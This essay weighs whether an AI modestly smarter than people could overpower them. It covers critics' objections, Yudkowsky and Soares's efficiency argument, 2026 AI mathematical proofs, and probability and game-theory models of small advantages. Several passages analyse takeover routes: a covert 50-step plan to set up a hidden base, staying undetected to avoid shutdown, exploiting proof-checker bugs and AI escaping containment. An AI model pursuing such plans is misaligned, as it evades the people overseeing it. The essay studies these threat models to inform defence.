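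Einstein could have grabbed his cat, but that would have been a test of strength, and the cat might have done well at it. Large groups can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks set out to kill the emus that were troubling farmers. The emus scattered, and the campaign failed.

But people do get cats to the vet. They put food in the carrier, wait until the cat is asleep or ask for a sedative. Australia later used bounties and fences against the emus. The animals in these stories won an encounter, but their victories were far from decisive because people still decided where the animals could live.

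Cegłowski's more serious point is that a very large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee understanding. An AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. This is less of a problem for an AI that is only slightly ahead of people and has learned from their writing. On the other hand, such an AI would have nothing like the sedatives and fences that people can use against animals. (He also mentions a brilliant roommate who spent his days playing video games, but that example concerns motive, not ability.)

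Adam Elkus writes about human stubbornness in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. For example, Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers who didn't dare contradict him. Informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and Putin received the reports he wanted to hear. Despite his power as a dictator, he misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. People also outwit machines that are supposed to manage them, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they worked together to push up the prices set by the companies' software.

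Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes stories of an AI takeover. He objects that only the humans in those stories suffer from friction. That is a fair criticism, but friction also slows the defenders, and an AI might suffer less of it than Putin did. It could give much of the work to copies of itself, which wouldn't have to fear its anger. Wherever it needed people, it would have the same trouble with them as anyone else.

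### Positions that nobody can win from

Erik Hoel, who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, goes further than any of these critics. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he isn't worried even by a hypothetical AI that is 100 times smarter than a person at every kind of problem people work on. He thinks he could beat it at chess, even out of practice, if it had only a king and pawns.

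His next example is *StarCraft*, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies. Hoel thinks great human players would probably win consistently with a 30-second head start, because an AI that thinks 100 times faster still can't make its factories work faster. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent has to defeat every nation without dying. That is like starting *StarCraft* with one drone when the opponent's bases already cover the map, and nobody can reliably win from there, however clever they are.

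These are thought experiments, not results, but the general point is hard to dispute, especially for an AI with only a small edge.

Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One reader replied that a good plan works whatever the weather. The same reader said Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great had been in a position to conquer the world, but both had started with vast resources, which rather supports Hoel. Another thought people were more likely to hand over control because they found an AI's decisions better than their own.

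That second reply shows that the weakness in Hoel's argument is the starting position. He gives the AI one drone, but companies and governments may give real systems money, passwords and responsibility long before any conflict begins. If so, the AI would start the game with bases. The argument is convincing for an AI that has just escaped with nothing, and it gives people a good reason to keep any AI close to that starting position.

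### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor draw a general distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They use it to argue that even "superintelligent" AI would not make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the disagreement is about whether a more capable model is necessarily more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't, because power also depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

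Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* in a guide later in 2025. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Before people can deploy it, companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each stage gives people a chance to intervene. Many of the limits on AI are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious cost.

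They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't base their thesis on these predictions, but they concede that it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

The main opposing paper, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to get around barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The paper also rejects the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare. It argues that size is vague too, since a long, thin snake might count as larger or smaller than a person, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. The analogy works for enormous differences.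 For small ones, the paper agrees that the question is subtle and says there is no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. Its argument therefore defends the idea of a vast gap but does little to show that an AI only slightly smarter than people could outsmart them.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how readily people give AI influence. Grace expects employers to hold back, because they can't verify what an AI values and will often prefer people or simpler tools for work that requires trust. AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users will determine how fast AI gains influence. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures measure different uses,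 and doctors don't have to follow the advice in either case, so neither shows how quickly people would give an AI authority to act.

The distinction between capability and power also means that limited capability doesn't rule out power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. The Sienickis, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose comparing AI's ability to do consequential things with people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They add that a widening gap between the two doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate.

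In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about slow adoption has an important limit, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to change. Whether misuse causes serious harm therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability. They are fairly hopeful, because automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders, who know their own systems best, made good use of them. But they also recall when teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Such organisations adopt new tools slowly, so the delays that keep AI from gaining power in ordinary work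 could give an attacker with a small edge more time to exploit that edge.

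## The case that the gap will be much larger than one step

Grace's objections concern an AI only somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Yudkowsky and Soares think this one-step advantage is the least people should expect to face, and they don't expect AI to stay near that level. They worry about systems that would be "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase Lawfare quotes.

### Why they expect more than one step

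Their book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it and gradually gains power. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight to superintelligence. They found this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. A real AI might not need to work its way up in steps that people can follow.

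One reason to expect a large gap is that the whole range of human intelligence may be small. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out Yudkowsky's argument that, measured by neurons or evolutionary work, the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. People tend to think the two are about equal. On this argument, an AI improving at a steady rate would take a long time to reach an ordinary person's level, then pass Einstein almost at once.

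Nothing obvious would stop an AI from improving once it is one step ahead of people. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It surpassed all human knowledge of Go in about a day, and it did not slow down once it had no better players to learn from.

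The history of chess gives less support to the idea that AI will pass through the human range quickly. Programs took about fifteen years to go from matching a strong amateur to beating human masters every time. AlphaZero crossed the human range in Go in a day, but only after researchers had spent decades on weaker Go programs. The argument from neurons may describe a single training run better than the progress of a whole field. If so, people could spend years facing AI that is only slightly ahead of them.

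People may also underestimate how far skill extends above their own. Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about Mr Humman, a small-town chess player who puts himself in the top tier of his club, alongside the man most of the town considers its champion. If he mistakes the best players in his club for the best in chess, he will badly underestimate a grandmaster. The parable explains how someone could miss a large gap, but it isn't evidence that there will be one between AI and people.

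### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a gap large enough for relative efficiency. They distinguish two kinds of relative efficiency in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, which is also on the book's website.

Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob in some domain if he can't predict any of the ways her estimates are wrong. Her estimates may be far off, but he can't tell whether they are too high or too low. The authors' example is the short-term price of a heavily traded asset. Suppose your uncle buys Nintendo shares because he likes *Super Mario Bros.* The people selling to him know about the game too. Even if only one hedge fund knew about it, that fund would buy shares and push up the price until it could make no more money from the knowledge. The price may be very different next week, but hardly anyone can predict whether it will be higher or lower.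 There are exceptions, such as some of the authors' friends, who made good money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if he can't predict any way in which she is failing to get what she wants. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* states the condition more exactly, requiring that her strategy be at least as good, by her own preferences, as the best one he can think of. For example, chess programs rate Magnus Carlsen as the strongest human player in history, so if he makes a move against you that looks bad, you look at the board again to see what you missed.

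Neither kind of efficiency requires perfection. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens would get the number wrong, but nobody on Earth could improve their answer by pointing out that hydrogen is light.

According to Arbital, no known agent is instrumentally efficient relative to people in general, except in very narrow domains. Large companies certainly aren't, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had recognised as a mistake for years. Yudkowsky's side can therefore answer Grace's comparison between AI and corporations by pointing out that outsiders can often see what a company is doing wrong, which they couldn't do with an efficient AI.

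A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects people discuss about AI, but that almost none of them require it. The commenter added that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when an AI becomes better than people in every way. Someone replied, conceding that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". This supports the one-step claim, because it means an AI could be dangerous long before anyone had to treat it as they treat Carlsen.

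### What an opponent can do

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing efficiency with being "a bit more skilled than you". A moderately better chess player will usually beat you, but will sometimes make a blunder that you correctly recognise. Defending against a slightly more skilled opponent therefore requires different methods from defending against an efficient one.

Suppose the weaker side wins a quarter of its contests. If it can survive its losses and make ten independent attempts, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A bank facing a slightly cleverer fraudster is in roughly this position. It can keep records, watch for a slip such as a reused address, and freeze the account when it finds one. Most of the frauds may succeed before then, but the bank can survive those losses and keep looking.

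Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach fails against an efficient adversary. The fraudster would have foreseen any slip the bank's staff could foresee, and an apparent slip might be bait. More attempts add little if they all draw on ideas the fraudster has already considered. They conclude that "the only winning move is not to play", meaning that people shouldn't build such a machine. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they favour making people smarter, but they don't think even enhanced humans could match a superintelligence.

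*AGI Ruin* adds that people may get no second attempt. Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but a sufficiently bad failure with a powerful one would leave nobody to learn from it. This would also matter against an AI with only a small advantage. If the first loss is final, the weaker side's chance in the example falls from 94% to 25%.

But an efficient opponent can still lose. The definition compares the strategies available to the agent, and sometimes none of them is good enough to win, as in Hoel's game against an AI with only a king and pawns. People could therefore limit an AI's options in advance, even if they couldn't catch its mistakes afterwards.

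Efficiency also depends on what help the opponent has. Yudkowsky and Soares say that you can't, "unaided", find better moves than Carlsen's. With the chess program Stockfish on a phone, a beginner can point out Carlsen's errors in seconds. If people had AI tools as strong as the AI they were facing, and could trust those tools, they might again be able to spot its mistakes.

### The proofs of late 2026

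Mathematics now offers the clearest evidence of a large gap. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson describes the day OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is NP-hard (roughly, computer scientists believe no fast method can do it). Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI's proof used a recursive construction to create "a completely new bizarre code", and called it "alien craziness".

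Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether a proof would take several more years, and he had replied, "don't be sure of such things anymore".

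A small advantage can be enough to solve a problem that has defeated everyone else, as Grace's example of problems of difficulty 9 and 10 shows, so one such solution doesn't prove that the solver is far ahead. The number and variety of results are better evidence, as are results that experts didn't expect. Computer scientists had wondered since the late 1960s how fast it is possible to multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers. The time grows as a power of the grid's width, and Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the best possible power was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (November 2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected proving that the power is greater than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

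Other cases suggest a smaller lead. The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, carried a $1 million prize. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson says that OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing to solve the version in which an outside force pushes the fluid. He says all of the work built on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As AI neared a proof of Unique Games, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). A reader of Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis suggested that a human might have proved it months earlier, in about 2% as many pages.

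Taken together, the results are hard to explain by a small edge, even though people were close behind on some problems and AI owed part of its lead to money and the quantity of work it did. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. If he is right, AI in his field is approaching the point where human advice no longer helps.

A machine can be far ahead of people while only slightly ahead of other machines. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson describes how Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

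### From theorems to people

Aaronson says the people now in the same position as his wife are those who cared about "crisply-stated problems". A system working on such a problem can make thousands of attempts in private, use the proof checker Lean to reject the failures, and publish the one that works. A system trying to win over a suspicious minister has no such checker. The minister will remember a clumsy attempt, and it may take months to find out whether a seemingly successful one achieved anything. Developers also have far fewer clear examples of successful persuasion to train a system on.

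Moshkovitz's first impressions of the Unique Games paper suggest how uneven AI abilities can be. She found many of the citations irrelevant and thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. An attempt to persuade people fails if it baffles them, even though a proof that baffles them can still be correct. But when she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, about one component of the proof, it pieced together a reasonable answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The bad writing may therefore reflect what the system was trying to produce, rather than a limit on its ability to explain.

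Another argument is that ability in mathematics should carry over to dealing with people. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and advanced algebra, although evolution never selected them for either. It predicts that AI with this ability will vastly outperform people, either immediately or very quickly. If the 2026 proofs came from such an ability, skill with people should be growing too, but it need not be if they came mainly from practice on problems with checkable answers. The proofs can't settle which explanation is right. Human mathematicians seldom run governments, so their example gives little reason to assume that the proofs came from a general ability.

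However, some tasks in a struggle with institutions have results that can be checked. A stolen password or a method of breaking into a server either works or doesn't. A lead like the one in mathematics could plausibly extend to those tasks first.

An adversary might also attack the checker. Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining flaws to prove something false. He sees no sign that this has happened. AI developers have had to retract several results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them.

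### Predicting the winner without the moves

One objection to the large-gap argument is that it can't be disproved. If a critic finds a flaw in one story of how AI would win, the argument's defenders can reply that a superintelligence would have found a better way. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Neil Chilson writes that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that they offer thought experiments instead.

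Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story will be wrong in its details. They argue in *Why did you pick this setup?* that an outcome can still be an "easy call" if almost every path leads to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the results of its moves better than the moves themselves.

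Arbital then describes a program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue makes a move that surprises you, it is probably a mistake, but if Deep Blue does, your position is probably worse than you thought.

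This argument shows that we can know something about a cleverer opponent, but not how strong a particular opponent is. People could be confident in Deep Blue because they knew the rules, its aim and its record in earlier games, but no AI has a comparable record of struggles against governments. The claim that "almost every path" leads to defeat is a claim about strength, so it needs its own evidence.

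Researchers can gather some of that evidence one domain at a time by testing whether human advice still improves an AI's results and whether people can point out its mistakes before the outcome is known. If negotiation experts could regularly do both, the AI would not be efficient relative to them in negotiation, even if it had proved many theorems.

Sceptics can also commit to a test in advance. Aaronson says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved one of the famous prize problems in mathematics. He thinks both have now happened, and he complains that many people respond by choosing a new test.

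## How small advantages add up in a contest

An AI only slightly better than people would lose many of its contests with them. It could still come out ahead if there were enough contests and no single loss kept it from competing again. We can calculate how much these conditions matter, but not how large an advantage any real AI has.

### Winning a match instead of a game

Chess players compare their strength using Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings gives a player's expected score, which is the average result per game when a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

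expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is ½. If a player leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56 and that player's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so one of the *Dota 2* steps described earlier, which triples the odds, is worth about 191 Elo points.

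Suppose there are no draws, so that the player with the 100-point lead wins 64% of her games and loses the rest. If she plays five games, she has an 11% chance of winning all of them, a 30% chance of winning four and a 34% chance of winning three. Her chance of winning a best-of-five match is the sum of these, or about 75%. In a best-of-101 match it is about 99.8%. The same calculation for other leads gives:

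| Rating lead | One game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | 53% | 61% |
| 50 points | 57% | 63% | 93% |
| 100 points | 64% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 200 points | 76% | 91% | over 99.99% |

Repetition helps the stronger player because luck tends to even out while the edge stays the same, but an edge one-tenth as large generally needs about a hundred times as many games. For example, a player with a 10-point lead would need a match of about 10,000 games to be as sure of winning as a player with a 100-point lead is in 101. A tiny advantage could therefore greatly help a company that sets thousands of prices a day but barely help a government that fights one war in a generation.

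*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, a chess engine rated 3358 in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. The essay treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

This calculation leaves out draws, which are common in top-level chess. An engine with an expected score of 94% might lose some games, or it might win 88% of them, draw the other 12%, and never lose a match. Engines have also improved since 2016. One rated 3600 would have an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. These figures are rough, because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

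A single game also contains many decisions, so a small advantage in each can add up. Suppose two players make 40 moves each, and the first serious mistake loses. One player makes such a mistake on 1% of her moves and the other on 2% of his. She wins about 47% of their games and loses about 24%, and the rest are draws. A spectator who watched ten moves would probably see no difference between the players.

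But making this game longer would never make her almost certain to win. If the players went on until somebody made a mistake, she would win about two-thirds of the time, however rare mistakes were. In a match, she can make up for an unlucky loss by winning later games, but here she can't because the first mistake ends the contest.

Winnings can also grow if the winner reinvests them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an investor who does 1% better than others every year, and says that such an edge is worth a billionaire's fortune. Over 50 years, money grows about 18-fold at 6% a year and about 29-fold at 7%. At those rates, if two investors started with equal amounts, the better one would take about 74 years to become twice as rich as the other, and longer if they had started with less. An AI that relied on compound growth would need a much larger edge, or much shorter cycles of investment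 and reward, to overtake people before they could respond.

### Plans in which every step has to work

Some plans fail completely if one step fails. Suppose an AI has to complete 50 steps to set up a hidden base of operations, including opening accounts, renting computers and hiring people who don't know whom they work for. If each step carries a 2% risk of exposure, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Lowering the risk per step by one and a half percentage points, to 0.5%, more than doubles the chance of success, to 78%.

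The relative advantage grows with the length of the plan. Over 200 steps, the less careful planner succeeds about 2% of the time and the more careful one about 37%, roughly twenty times as often. But the more careful planner still fails about 63% of the time, so a long secret plan is likely to fail even if the planner is much better at such plans than anyone else.

Shortening a plan can help almost as much as lowering the risk at each step. With a 2% risk per step, a 20-step plan succeeds 67% of the time. Catching and repairing half of all errors also helps, because it lowers the effective risk from 2% to 1%, and a 50-step plan then succeeds 61% of the time instead of 36%. This is one reason to treat operational skill as more than cleverness. Someone who keeps a plan short and has a second supplier ready in case the first asks awkward questions may beat a cleverer person whose plan depends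 on 50 things going right.

By the same arithmetic, a brilliant but unreliable agent can do worse than a dull, reliable one. If the brilliant agent's plan would bring in ten times as much as its rival's, but each step carries a 10% risk of a fatal mistake, it succeeds over 50 steps about once in 200 attempts. The rival, with a 0.5% risk per step, succeeds 78% of the time and gains about fifteen times as much on average. An AI that typically makes better decisions than a person could therefore be worse at long plans if its rare mistakes were bad enough. Tests that report only average performance can miss this weakness.

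Defenders can face the same problem. A bank that stops 99% of attempted break-ins has about an 87% chance of letting at least one through if criminals try 200 times. Which side has to succeed every time can matter more than a modest difference in skill. An AI that must stay hidden has to succeed every time, because one discovery could lead people to shut it down. So does a hospital whose computers anyone can attack from abroad, as long as attackers face no consequences for failing.

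### Why multiplied qualities give unequal results

The chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances of success at each step. The qualities behind a person's work can multiply in the same way. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calls this a "leaky pipeline", because work can be lost at every stage.

Suppose that ten independent qualities each multiply a person's output by either 0.8 or 1.25, with equal chances. Someone with five of each produces 1 unit of work. About one person in a thousand has the higher value for all ten qualities and produces 9.3 units, about 87 times as much as someone with the lower value for all ten, who produces 0.11. If the qualities were added instead of multiplied, the best person would produce only 56% more than the worst.

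Such multiplication typically produces a log-normal distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of many independent terms tends to follow a bell curve. Output itself is lopsided, with most people producing modest amounts and a few producing enormous ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that many careers and intellectual achievements roughly follow this pattern.

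If output is the product of several abilities, small advantages add up when they occur in many of those abilities at once. An AI 10% better than its rival at each of ten things would produce about 2.6 times as much. But one serious weakness can cancel the gain. If the AI is 25% better than a person at nine things but one-tenth as good at the tenth, perhaps because nobody will sign a contract with it, its total output is only about three-quarters of the person's. Predicting who would win therefore requires knowing the AI's weakest relevant ability as well as its average.

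### One step ahead, literally

In many contests, the best move depends on what the other side will do, which depends on what the other side expects. Level-k reasoning is a simple model of this. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

Economists often study this with a guessing game. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. If the reasoning continues forever, the guess reaches 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

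Yet 0 is the right answer only if the other players also follow the reasoning to its end. If everyone else guesses 33, the target is 22, so a guess of 22 wins. A player who guesses 0 misses by 22 and does worse than everyone else, who miss by only 11. To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the group. A player capable of a hundred steps can still win, but only by working out that the others take one step and then stopping at two.

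In Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), groups of 15 to 18 people played for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In the four groups asked to guess two-thirds of the average, the first-round average was about 37, and nobody chose 0. The best possible choice was about 25, close to a level-2 guess, and about a quarter of the players guessed in that range. Only a small minority reasoned three or more steps. Many people were already playing about as well as anyone could, so a deeper thinker would have had little room to improve on them.

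Other groups do better or worse. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) compiled results from 24 sets of guessing games. A group of chief executives had an average guess of 38, about the same as a group of eighty-year-olds. Portfolio managers averaged 24 and game theorists 19. The paper proposed a model in which each player believes that all the others think fewer steps ahead, and makes the best reply to a mixture of them. An average of 1.5 steps fitted the results of many different games. In guessing games where 0 was the equilibrium, people earned more from their own choices than they would have by always choosing 0.

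When only two people play, a guess of 0 can't lose, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. For example, against a guess of 33, the average is 16.5 and the target is 11, which is closer to 0 than to 33. This strategy requires no knowledge of the opponent, whereas in the larger game a player has to understand the others' mistakes. Chess is more like the two-player game, since a perfect player could rely on the board alone, while persuasion, markets and politics are more like the larger one.

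### What it is worth to read people better

A betting game that Camerer and colleagues discuss shows how one extra step of reasoning can give a player an advantage. Two players each decide whether to bet, and the bet takes place only if both agree. The first player knows that the situation is either A, where she would win 32, or B, where she would lose 28. The bet looks favourable if she considers only those amounts, but the second player can recognise situation A, knows that he would lose there and refuses to bet. The bet can therefore go ahead only in situation B, where the first player loses. In an experiment, 77% of the first players bet anyway, while none of the second players agreed to bet in situation A.

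The first players' mistake was to consider the possible outcomes without asking why anyone would accept the other side of the bet. An opponent who thought one step further could repeatedly make money from this without predicting the future. A company can make the same mistake when it wins an auction because every better-informed bidder has dropped out.

Camerer and colleagues also estimated how much players would gain by understanding one another better. For five collections of games, they compared what people earned with what they would have earned by making the best reply to the model's predictions. Those replies would have raised earnings by 7% to 40%. Knowing exactly how often the other players made each choice would have raised earnings by 13% to 116%, and by less than 50% in four of the five collections.

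These figures support a modest version of the one-step claim. Better predictions would have raised earnings in every collection of games, and an agent that played thousands of such games would gain each time. But in most of these games, even perfect knowledge of how people usually behave would not have doubled anybody's earnings. These were laboratory games with small prizes and rules that limited what anyone could win. Real contests may allow much larger gains, though they also give the losers more reason to think carefully.

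Some evidence suggests that people think harder when more is at stake. In a variant of the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated that players took about twice as many steps of reasoning when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. An advantage measured against people with little to lose may therefore shrink when the stakes are high.

### Diminishing returns to deeper reasoning

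In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested whether being many steps ahead is better than being one step ahead, using simulated players who differed in how deeply they reasoned about other minds.

Their simplest game was rock–paper–scissors. A zero-order player expects the opponent to repeat earlier choices, so he chooses scissors against someone who has often played paper. A first-order player imagines the opponent's point of view. If he has often played paper, he realises that the opponent expects paper again and will choose scissors, so he chooses rock. A second-order player anticipates the rock and chooses paper. The researchers matched each kind of player against opponents one order lower, in 500 series of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds.

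First-order players clearly beat zero-order ones, and second-order players clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order players beat second-order ones by only a small margin. In rock–paper–scissors, fourth-order players had no advantage over third-order ones, and the side that learned faster from earlier games usually won.

Rock–paper–scissors has only three moves, which might leave too little room for deep reasoning, so De Weerd and colleagues added a bidding game that required planning over several rounds and two versions of rock–paper–scissors with five moves. The returns to deeper reasoning diminished in these games too. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) later reported that the benefits similarly declined above second-order reasoning for agents who traded with one another.

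According to the researchers, the third-order player has difficulty because his second-order opponent keeps changing how she plays, which makes her hard to model. When she finds that none of her predictions work, she loses confidence in them and goes back to simple play. The third-order player adjusts, her predictions start working again, and she returns to more complex play. These changes partly protect her from a deeper thinker, even though she hasn't understood his strategy.

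She could also protect herself by choosing at random. In these games, neither a random player nor her opponent can gain a lasting advantage. People are bad at producing random sequences, so they would do better to use dice.

This suggests that an AI could get most of the benefit of reasoning about other minds from being one or two steps ahead, which favours the one-step claim over the view that only a huge gap would be dangerous. But people can already manage second-order reasoning at least some of the time, so they may already take the most valuable steps. An AI's advantage would more likely come from reasoning this way every time, including when a person would be tired or in a hurry. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games, remembering an opponent's past behaviour seemed to help more than reasoning about her mind, and software can easily keep a complete record of that behaviour.

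### Language models in guessing games

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) compared language models' play in the guessing game with people's. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University, where some of the researchers work. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people.

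Among people whose average guess was 37, the target would be about 25. The models' guess of 18 would have missed it by 7, compared with 12 for a typical human guess, but would have lost to anyone who guessed 22. The models reasoned further than people do and didn't fully allow for people reasoning less far.

Players can make the same mistake about AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) examined how people play the guessing game against language models in a laboratory experiment with real money. According to its abstract, as quoted in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, people chose significantly lower numbers against models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. If the models guess around 18, the target in a large group of them is about 12, so 0 is too low. But the result also shows that people change their strategy when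 they think the opponent is cleverer, so they don't give an AI a fixed strategy to exploit.

Because the guessing game is famous, a model may have read the answer instead of working it out. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built less familiar games in which nearly every level of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68 and a level-2 player for 66.

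Four models played four such games, up to level 10, far beyond the one or two levels that people typically use. When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the models usually chose exactly the right move, with accuracy between 71% and 93% depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right only about half the time but was almost always within one level. It calculated each step correctly but tended to stop one step too soon.

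The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 earlier moves. Even with little random noise in those moves, accuracy was 80–90% in the asking game, 10–18% in an auction and less than 3% in a bargaining game. The models could follow a long chain of reasoning but often couldn't tell how long it should be. As the guessing game shows, judging the length is the harder part of being one step ahead. Their accuracy was higher when their written reasoning explicitly considered what the opponent expected them to do. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 40% in those cases and 19% in the others, though the model reasoned this way in only 6% of trials.

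These results don't show the limits of AI in 2026. Two of the models were small, and Zhang and Sarkar used a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse the reasoning. The weakness they found may also be easy to reduce, since the models did better when they considered the opponent's expectations. A mistake could also make little difference to the payoff. When the best request in the asking game was 50, the models often asked for 70, which lowered their payoff only from 74 to 70.

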